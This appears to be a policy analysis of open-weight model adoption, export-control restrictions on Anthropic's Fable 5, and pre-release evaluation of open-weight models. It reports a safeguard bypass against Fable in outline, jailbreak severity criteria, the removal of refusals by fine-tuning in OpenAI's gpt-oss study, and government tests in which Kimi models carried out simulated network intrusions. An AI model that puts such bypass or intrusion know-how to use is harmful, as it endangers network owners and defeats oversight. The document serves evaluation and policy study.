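Researchers have to say which model they used, so their papers provide better evidence of model use than most commercial work does. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles and found 157,446 published between January 2023 and June 2026 that used a language model in the research. Software filtered out papers that only mentioned a model and statements about using ChatGPT to polish the text.

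Dunivin concentrated on papers that used a single family of models, because papers that use several are often comparisons, where including Llama or Qwen is weak evidence of preference. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these single-family papers used an open-weight family. OpenAI's GPT family appeared in 44.2%, down from 80.9% in 2023. Qwen appeared in 22.0%, half of the open-weight share.

Much of the recent growth in researchers' use of open-weight models came from Chinese researchers using Chinese models, though Western researchers used open-weight models too. After adjusting for other differences, 37.1% of the 2026 papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For open-weight models from other countries, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Dunivin doubts that the growth is explained by advocates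 of open science, who have long urged researchers to use models that others can inspect and rerun.

Papers appear months or years after the work, so the 2026 figures reflect models that researchers chose earlier. They also don't cover routine office use. But science is one field where open-weight models have a large share of both users and tokens.

### Why the measures disagree

| Measure | Latest open-weight figure | Main omissions |
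|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 78%, week of November 23, 2026 | Direct contracts, most consumer apps, private machines |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway (Gillin) | 56%, August 2026 | The same |
| Tokens on Databricks-hosted models (Blake) | 30.9%, November 2026 | Models that other companies host |
| Business usage (Menlo Ventures) | 19%, 2026 | Consumers |
| Business spending (Menlo Ventures) | 4%, 2026 | Consumers; self-run models cost little to license |
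| Businesses that pay a model-serving platform (Ramp) | 6.4% of AI-spending businesses, August 2026 | Self-run models |
| Business spending (Kharazian) | About 1%, December 2026 | Self-run models |
| Single-family research papers (Dunivin) | 44.0%, first half of 2026 | All use outside published research |

OpenRouter says that it "isn't the whole market", and the largest omission from the router figures is direct use. People who chat in the ChatGPT or Gemini apps do not go through OpenRouter, and neither does a bank with its own OpenAI contract. These users overwhelmingly use closed models, because closed developers own the apps and sign the contracts.

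An invented example shows how much this can matter. Let *r* be the router's share of all tokens in the world, *a* the open-weight share on the router, and *b* the open-weight share everywhere else. The open-weight share of all use is then

$$s = ra + (1-r)b$$

Suppose the world uses 1,000 trillion tokens a week and the router carries 50 trillion of them, so *r* is 5%. Open-weight models have 60% of the router's traffic, or 30 trillion tokens. They have 5% of the other 950 trillion, or 47.5 trillion. Their share of all use is 77.5 trillion out of 1,000 trillion, just under 8%.

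If the share on the router rose from 60% to 80%, the worldwide share would rise by only one percentage point. If the share elsewhere were 30% instead of 5%, the worldwide share would be about 32%, with the router's figures unchanged. The worldwide share therefore depends almost entirely on *b*, the share elsewhere, which router data cannot measure. The Databricks and Menlo figures give some idea of *b* for businesses, but they exclude consumers and much private use.

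### Who adopts, and for which tasks

In Ramp's data, the median company that paid for a model-serving platform spent $248 per employee on AI in June 2026, about 23 times as much as the median AI-spending business. Nearly all of these companies still paid for closed models, with 93.2% paying Anthropic, 85.8% paying OpenAI, and 96.4% paying at least one of the two. Ramp interprets this to mean that cheaper models let these firms do more with AI.

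Businesses mostly give open-weight models the simpler jobs. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business-software company DevRev, told Gillin that many customer-service and employee-help tasks need only a smaller model, and that open-weight models are almost as accurate as frontier ones on his company's benchmark. As advantages besides lower prices, Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) lists the ability to fine-tune a model and greater assurance that a supplier won't train a competing product on the customer's data.

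Kharazian disputes the idea that companies move to lightweight models as they learn what they need. Among businesses on Ramp, models priced above $15 per million output tokens account for 25% of AI spending in the first month after a business spends $100 on AI, and 64% by the twenty-first month. Because these models are expensive, their share of the work must be smaller than their share of spending, but experienced customers evidently still find tasks worth the higher price.

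Individuals have used open-weight models differently. In 2025 about 52% of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter went to role-play, such as interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters, while 15 to 20% went to programming. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players prefer open-weight models partly because content filters restrict them less. For Chinese open-weight models, the role-play share was lower, at about 33%, and 39% of tokens went to programming and technology.

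Those proportions are rough because they come from software that sorted a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts into topics. It read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, and only for customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The proportions also predate the boom in agents. Agents accounted for most of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2026, and OpenRouter attributes the change in its rankings to their use of open-weight models, so role-play has probably become a much smaller share of the total.

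People who run models at home give other reasons. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum about running models on one's own computer. Members valued privacy, freedom to experiment, and a model that a provider could not suddenly change or withdraw, and some wanted to avoid what they saw as censorship. Complicated software and the better performance of closed models put others off. The posts run only to January 2025, so the performance gap may discourage fewer people now. The forum's members are also enthusiasts, who are not typical of users in general.

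### Hosted services and private machines

OpenRouter records only hosted use, so some company could inspect the requests. The same is true of the 30.9% at Databricks and of what businesses buy from model-serving platforms.

None of these publishers measures how much open-weight use takes place on private machines. The best clue is model size, because the small models that dominate downloads are also the ones that people most often run themselves. Aubakirova and colleagues warn that companies like OpenRouter can't see much of this use. Of the downloads of models that Longpre and colleagues counted as less than a year old, 16.4% were from an account that repackages models for LM Studio, a program for running them on personal computers.

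The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most people who use the strongest ones probably do so through a hosting service, while private use is mainly many people running weaker models. Companies with their own data centres are an exception. One such company could download a model once and process an enormous number of tokens with it.

Companies that host open-weight models can monitor how they are used, but don't necessarily do so. OpenRouter sorted prompts by topic, which shows that a router can examine them automatically, but it did this to study usage, and customers could decline. Monitoring is also harder to coordinate than it is for a closed model. The number of companies running models for OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year, and several often compete to serve the same model. Anthropic can notice when one customer makes a hundred suspicious requests to Claude.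 If a customer splits the same number of requests evenly among ten hosts of an open-weight model, each host sees only ten and may not recognise the pattern unless the router or the other hosts share information.

### What adoption means for risk

Accidents become more common as a system is used more. If an agent wrongly deletes a customer's files once in every ten million requests, a billion requests a week would cause about 100 such accidents, and two billion about 200. Adoption by agents matters especially because they act on other systems. In October 2026, agents on OpenRouter used a tool in 80% of their requests, compared with 1% for human users. Requests and actions are a better guide to accident risk than tokens, since an agent does not become more dangerous each time it rereads the same file.

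Even so, the open-weight share doesn't measure how much use has escaped review, because many people use closed models that are probably too weak for the American framework to cover. In early autumn, frontier models such as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol accounted for only 45% of the tokens in Ramp's data, while cheaper models from the same companies drove the growth. The framework's benchmark also tests hacking ability, so a pass would be little evidence of whether a model gives bad medical advice or deletes the wrong folder. A hospital that replaces a closed model with an open-weight one may lose less from the missing government test than from the developer's inability to correct a fault for everyone.

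Serious misuse depends much less on a model's popularity. A criminal group needs only one capable model, whether that model has 5% of the market or 60%. Wide adoption can help attackers indirectly, by leading developers to publish better tools and more hosts to offer the model, but attackers can download the weights from the day they are released.

Usage figures would not reveal such a group either. A thousand runs of UK AISI's simulated network attack, at up to 100 million tokens each, would use at most 100 billion tokens, or 0.04% of what OpenRouter processed in the last full week of November. If the attackers ran the model on their own machines, their usage would not appear in OpenRouter's figures at all.

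## Whether restricting closed models moves users to open ones

The worry that restricting closed models drives people to open-weight ones contains three claims: that review delays send ordinary customers to open-weight models, that restrictions send would-be misusers there, and that restricting a closed model makes less sense once a comparable open-weight model is available. Traffic and sales figures can test the claim about customers, but they show almost nothing about misusers, because there are few of them. The case for a restriction depends on what misusers could do without the closed model, so it could weaken even if no customer switched.

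The closest thing to a natural experiment came in June 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted Project Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

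On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

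Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained what had prompted the order. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic objected on the first day that other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could do the same without any bypass. By the end of June, it had tested more models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are correct, attackers could still get everything in that report by downloading Kimi, despite the order.

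Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its tests covered only the flaws in one report. The tests are good evidence that this bypass added little risk, but they did not test whether Kimi K2.7 could match everything Fable might do if someone defeated its safeguards completely. Officials may have feared that a small bypass would lead to a larger one.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security problems proactively, contribute to standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more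 harmless coding requests, which the system then passed to the weaker Opus 4.8.

While Fable was offline, Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 and used the timing to promote it. "Frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people," the company wrote on social media. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, predicted that the order would "push scale for Chinese open-source models" (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

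### Usage before, during and after

Some traffic data seem to support Shah's prediction. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated weekly shares of tokens on OpenRouter and concluded that GLM had taken business from Anthropic. Fable 5 was available for only the first four days of the second week.

| Developer or model | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
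| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Anthropic's share of traffic fell by 3.1 percentage points between the second week and the fourth, but the Chinese developer MiniMax's share fell by 4.3. GLM-5.2 may therefore have replaced other Chinese models more than it replaced Claude. Anthropic's loss also looks larger because the comparison starts in the week Fable launched. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5% from that week, from 5.95 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion, but even without Fable it ended the month more than a fifth above its level in the week before the launch, which was roughly 4.6 trillion (19.1% of 24 trillion).

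The daily figures separate the two events better. From June 13 to June 15, Fable was unavailable and GLM-5.2 had not yet come out. On those days the older GLM-5.1 processed between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, less than its usual 63 billion. On June 17, the day after GLM-5.2 came out, the two GLM models together processed 600 billion. Customers came to Z.ai after it released a new model, but hardly any came in the preceding days, when Anthropic had already lost Fable. This test covers only three days, two of them on a weekend, and some of Fable's users may have tried other open-weight models first.

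Vercel's monthly figures cover a longer period.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of tokens | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | 26% | 61% |
| May | At least 17% (DeepSeek alone) | Under 4% | 32% | 65% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | 32% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 30% | 65% |

Anthropic's share of tokens did not fall in June, when Fable was withdrawn. Its share of spending fell four points from May, but losing Fable cannot easily explain that drop, because Fable did not exist in May. OpenAI's share of spending rose from 13.3% to 16.1% in the same month, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). If expensive work did leave Anthropic, much of it probably went to another closed developer.

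The open-weight share was already rising fast before the order. DeepSeek went from less than 1% of Vercel's tokens in April to 17% in May, after it released V4. Yicai Global reported in November that Chinese models together had been ahead of all others on OpenRouter for 30 weeks in a row, which means the run began around the start of May. American companies using OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since February 8, according to CNBC figures cited by Quartz. The share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

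The rise also continued after Fable returned. Open-weight models' share of Vercel's tokens rose from 28.4% on June 24 to a record 62% on August 22 (Constellation Research, *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, 2026). If Fable's absence had been the main cause, growth should have slowed in July.

Lasting distrust is harder to rule out, because a company that lost access to a model overnight might spend the next two months arranging an alternative and move its traffic only after the model was back. But payment records do not show a jump. The share of AI-spending businesses on Ramp that paid a model-serving platform grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month both before and after the withdrawal, though Fortune took the share as a sign of a minor shift.

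According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Fable's daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level in July, but nine in ten of the teams that used it that month were new to it. This doesn't show that the withdrawal drove customers away from Anthropic, because Fable had been on sale for only four days in June and most teams had not had time to try it. If 100 teams used it in June, all of them returned, and 900 others joined during July, nine in ten of July's teams would be new although nobody had left. To measure the loss, Vercel would have to report how many of the June teams came back.

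### Price and other causes

Price is a simpler explanation for much of the switching, and the price gap existed both before and after the order. Summerville said that Chinese open-weight models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. Fortune (2026) lists prices per million output tokens (the text a model writes) of $50 for Fable 5, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

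Companies that switched completely tend to give price as the reason. Lindy, an AI start-up with just over two dozen employees, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll. It moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, called the switch "a very, very simple business decision" because DeepSeek was ten times cheaper (WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*). The delivery company DoorDash moved only part of its work, giving simpler coding tasks to Kimi.

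Cheap models had existed for years, though, so price alone does not explain why the surge began in May. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) argues that DeepSeek V4 was the first model at its price that was good enough for products with real customers. GLM-5.2 then extended the use of open-weight models to harder work. *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that it came second to Opus 4.8 on three tests of coding tasks that last several hours. GLM-5.2 would probably have won many customers in June whether or not Fable was on sale.

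Listed prices can exaggerate the saving. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens, compared with 41,000 for Opus 4.8 and 16,000 for GPT-5.5. A customer who switched from GPT-5.5 to a model that cost one-fifth as much per token but used 2.6 times as many tokens would save about half rather than four-fifths.

Anthropic is also unusually vulnerable to customers cutting costs. An OpenAI customer can save money by moving to GPT-5 Nano, which costs about a sixth of the average price on Vercel's gateway. Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, costs just over two-thirds of the average, so its customers often have to switch providers to save much. Anthropic's share could therefore fall for reasons unrelated to government action.

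### Withdrawals and review delays

Even if the order pushed some customers towards open-weight models, a 30-day review before launch would have a weaker effect. A withdrawal breaks products that already depend on the model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows for anything that still called Fable or Mythos. During a review before launch, no customer has built anything on the new model, and the older models keep working.

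The June order left Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models available, so most of Fable's users could go back to the model they had used the week before.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better comparison. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes how the government asked for a preview of the models before their wider release in July. OpenAI held them back in late June. Its share of Vercel's tokens rose from 10.3% in June to 12.8% in July, with no sign of customers leaving because of the delay. The increase is weak evidence, though, because 85% of the added volume went to the cheap GPT-5 Nano.

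Repeated delays could still persuade users who were already close to switching, because the delays would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier. They would matter little to a company that chose an open-weight model for its price.

Unpredictable rules may drive away more customers than a short, known delay would. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that companies and governments would look at models from outside the United States until Washington made its criteria clear. Foreign customers have the strongest reason to do so, because the June order excluded them by nationality. The secrecy of the August framework adds to the uncertainty.

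### How much misuse a restriction prevents

People who want to misuse a model behave differently from customers, and much less is known about them. SecurityBrief reports that industry observers believe attackers already privately use tools comparable to Anthropic's, but it doesn't report how many attackers moved from closed models to open ones.

A simple model at least makes clear what one would need to know. Suppose a restriction shuts a group of misusers out of a closed model. A fraction *s* of them turn to an open-weight model that is *r* times as useful for their purpose, and the rest give up. The group keeps *s* × *r* of the benefit it would have had, so the restriction removes

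$$1 - sr$$

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Fraction who switch (*s*) | Relative usefulness of the open-weight model (*r*) | Benefit removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 60% |

With 80% switching, the restriction removes 60% of the benefit if the open-weight model is half as useful, but only 20% if it is equally useful. The last row shows that a restriction can still remove much of the benefit when the open-weight model is equally useful, if most misusers don't switch. Some may lack the hardware or skill to run a large model, or may not trust a stranger's copy with the refusals removed. But hosted services and ready-made copies reduce these obstacles, and a determined criminal group would probably switch.

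Relative usefulness depends on the task. For finding the flaws in Amazon's report, *r* was about 1, because Kimi K2.7 could find them too. For a long intrusion, *r* could be far lower, because a model that does well on short puzzles may stall partway through.

The share of the benefit that a restriction removes also changes with time. Suppose *s* stays at 0.8, while *r* is 0.5 for the first four months and 1 for the next two. Over the six months, the restriction removes an average of (4 × 60% + 2 × 20%) ÷ 6 ≈ 47% of the benefit. Something like this probably happened in hacking between June and November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5, although nobody can read *r* directly from test scores.

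The formula leaves out monitoring. A developer that allows access can watch for abuse and report it, but it can't monitor a misuser who switches to a private copy of an open model. A restriction that only causes misusers to switch could therefore be worse than no restriction. The formula also treats all misusers as equally dangerous. If the most capable are the most likely to switch, a restriction that stops half the group may prevent much less than half the harm.

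Restrictions also harm legitimate users, and this harm does not shrink as open-weight models improve. Fable's wide safety margin, for example, blocks some legitimate programming and defensive work. Suppose misusers with unrestricted access would do 100 units of harm, and a restriction does 30 units of harm to legitimate users. With *s* at 0.8, the restriction is worthwhile when *r* is 0.5, because it prevents 60 units. When *r* reaches 1, it prevents only 20, which is less than the harm it does. In this limited sense, a comparable open-weight model does weaken the case for restricting a closed one. For a pandemic virus, though, the harm might be so large that preventing even a fifth of it would justify almost any inconvenience.

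### Company rules that depend on rivals

Some developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards required at each level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

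The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

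In June 2026 Anthropic applied the same idea to jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. It is drafting a severity scale for them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Three of the four criteria are how many kinds of attack a jailbreak enables, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. The other is "How far beyond existing tools does the jailbreak take the user?" A jailbreak scores low on this criterion if weaker, widely available models can do the same thing. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on it, so a government using this scale would have had less reason to order the withdrawal.

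The argument for such rules is that strict safeguards on one model do little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. The safeguards also burden honest customers and may send them to a developer that takes fewer precautions. A written clause is more honest than a promise the company would quietly abandon under pressure, and OpenAI's conditions at least require it to tell the public.

However, each developer can cite another's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own. If one company does this, its relaxed model becomes part of the next company's baseline, much as successive open-weight releases can raise the baseline. The company also decides for itself whether the change is justified, at a time when it is losing customers to the rival. And two unguarded models are more dangerous than one if some misusers would not have bothered to switch. In the example above, the restriction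 still removed 20% of the benefit when the open-weight model was just as good.

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than a rival's offers little protection when the rival is an open-weight model. Anyone can remove that model's safeguards, so almost any filter on a closed model would meet the condition. A fixed minimum would offer more protection, such as monitoring accounts and blocking the most dangerous biological requests regardless of what other developers release.

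How well these clauses work also depends on who decides that the rival is comparable. A company that relied on DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro, rather than CAISI's, could have relaxed its safeguards half a year too early, so the clauses need reliable independent testing of open-weight models.

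## Whether open-weight models can be evaluated in time

The American and British testing bodies needed only a week in July 2026 to measure how well Kimi K3, a new open-weight model, could hack. But the risk of publishing weights also depends on what others can modify the model to do after release. Estimating that takes longer and costs far more, and few developers attempt it.

### The worst later version

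The developer of an open-weight model cannot keep its safeguards in place or fix every copy after release, so Tse and colleagues recommend testing how capable a skilled, well-funded group could make the model by training it further. They also argue that an ability should count as dangerous at a lower measured level in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because the release reaches every kind of user at once and the developer cannot exclude any of them.

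Testing an open-weight model at release can greatly underestimate what it will be able to do after further training. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2's base model. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the hacking test ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to news.baeke.info (2026).

Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had weights built on the same base. Most of them lacked data, staff and computers like Z.ai's, but a rival company or a government might have them. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models. If so, tests that leave the safeguards on become less informative as open-weight models get larger.

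### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., August 2025) describes the best-documented attempt to measure the worst case, in which OpenAI acted as an attacker against its own gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights. OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could not build a model of this quality from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

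The team first trained a version that almost never refused a request, and found that it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make the model as good as possible at biology and hacking, and let it search the web for biology. The biology tests included finding errors in laboratory instructions and working out why an experiment had failed. For hacking, the team used competition puzzles and five small simulated networks.

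The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. It was also weaker at hacking. In further tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528.

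OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so its comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what people could already download, which is a safer error than understating it.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to check its method. METR (2025), a research nonprofit, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests fully met. The sixth was for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not reveal them, so outsiders who examine the scores still cannot check the judgement that OpenAI based on them.

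The review was narrow in other ways. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It also did not ask METR to consider a group with more resources than the imagined adversary, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and published the result. That omission looks more serious now than it did in 2025, because GLM-5.3 has since shown how far a well-equipped developer can improve an existing model.

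### What later releases did

Few developers followed OpenAI's example. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the review's criteria for evaluations suited to open weights, and most met none.

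The count gives weak and strong models equal weight. A small model that could not help anyone do serious harm hardly needs a million-dollar test, so the finding does not mean 36 dangerous families went unexamined. But if worst-case testing had become normal practice after gpt-oss, more than one family should have passed.

Some developers have since taken less demanding precautions. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, assessed its Inkling models mainly for their marginal risk over existing open-weight models, and its model card reported no material increase. This is a reasonable test for a model behind the frontier, as the company acknowledges Inkling is, but it cannot show that a model stronger than everything already available for download is safe to release.

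On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, Axios reported. Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Wagner works at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation that wrote its risk framework with Z.ai. Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

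### Protections meant to survive modification

If developers could make a model hard to adapt for dangerous uses, they could worry less about the worst version someone might later make of it. Few were trying to do this in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open-weight releases of Meta, xAI, Z.ai or Alibaba.

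The most promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because users cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models given safeguards after training, with no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. One team's filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

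How well filtering training data works depends on what developers remove and how thoroughly. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow topics or for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. OpenAI cut several sets of biology data by about half for gpt-oss, with little effect. The model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Half the data is still a lot to learn from, so this result is weaker evidence against removing all of it.

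Even a thorough filter controls only what the model learns in training. A capable model may still be able to use the missing information if a user supplies it or the model finds it on the web.

Hacking is hard to filter out of training data because attackers, defenders and ordinary programmers use many of the same skills. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and practice tasks but kept general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, so the filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

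Filtering did reduce the model's hacking ability, but the filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, and UK AISI later found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot had said that it aimed to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights. It probably succeeded, since two newer OpenAI models have completed a simulated network that Kimi could not. But an open-weight model could meet this aim and still be as dangerous as the best closed one. Moonshot's comparison also does not show how much of the lost ability someone else could restore with further training.

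Other protections are less mature. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, but researchers have found that these methods tend to hide the knowledge instead, and a little further training can bring it back. Others have tried to store risky abilities in separate parts of a model and release the model without them, but so far only with small models. Encryption that would let a model run only on authorised hardware is also untried on frontier models. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests of such defences can make them look more durable than they are.

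### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI completed a joint preliminary assessment of the model's hacking ability within a week and published it on July 23, four days before the weights were due.

In the first test, ExploitBench, models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. They earned credit for each stage they reached, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code, which can give the attacker control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, a little above the 21.4% it scored in CAISI's separate evaluation.

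For the second test, the agencies used the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network from UK AISI's earlier work. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws for which the model ran code of its choice | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
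| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind on average. Its single complete attack still matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. If the true success rate were 10%, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But one success in ten attempts is compatible with any true rate from well under 1% to about 45%, so the test is weak evidence of how often the attack would work. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks without human help if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

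Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies tested the American models without the safeguards used in their public versions, so the scores understate how much more help an ordinary would-be attacker could get from Kimi than from the public American models.

The assessment had several limits. The agencies could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path for the attack. The published results are also for Kimi K3 as Moonshot offered it, without further training, so they show the least that someone with the weights could achieve.

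Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI had announced on July 17 that once the weights were released, it would test the model in the same way as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its next major result on the series came on December 8 and was for K3.1 Pro.

By then the institute was using networks with basic defences, such as real-time antivirus software on every machine. Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a harder version of one network in one attempt, while Mythos 5 came close but failed. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it or bypass its safeguards. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the testers again used Moonshot's hosted service, although the weights had been public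 for a month. This test therefore did not measure the most dangerous later version of the model either.

### Tests against release dates

Kimi K3 is the only leading open-weight model of 2026 in this timeline that government testers published results on before its weights were due.

| Model | Announced | Weights public | Test results | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | August 2025 | OpenAI's own worst-case study | Tests done before release |
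| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | April 2026 | CAISI, May 1 | Within a month after |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | June 16, 2026 | UK AISI, July 17 | 31 days after |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | Due by July 27 | UK AISI and CAISI, July 23 | 4 days before the due date |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | About August 28 | Z.ai's evaluation with security partners | Tests done before release |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 24, 2026 | November 4 | UK AISI, December 8 | 34 days after |

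Moonshot left 11 days between the hosted launch and the release of the weights for each of the two Kimi models, and Z.ai left two weeks for GLM-5.3. During that time, testers can use the hosted model without early access from the developer. A seven-day test like the one for Kimi K3 fits easily if the testers are ready on the first day. However, no rule requires developers to leave any interval.

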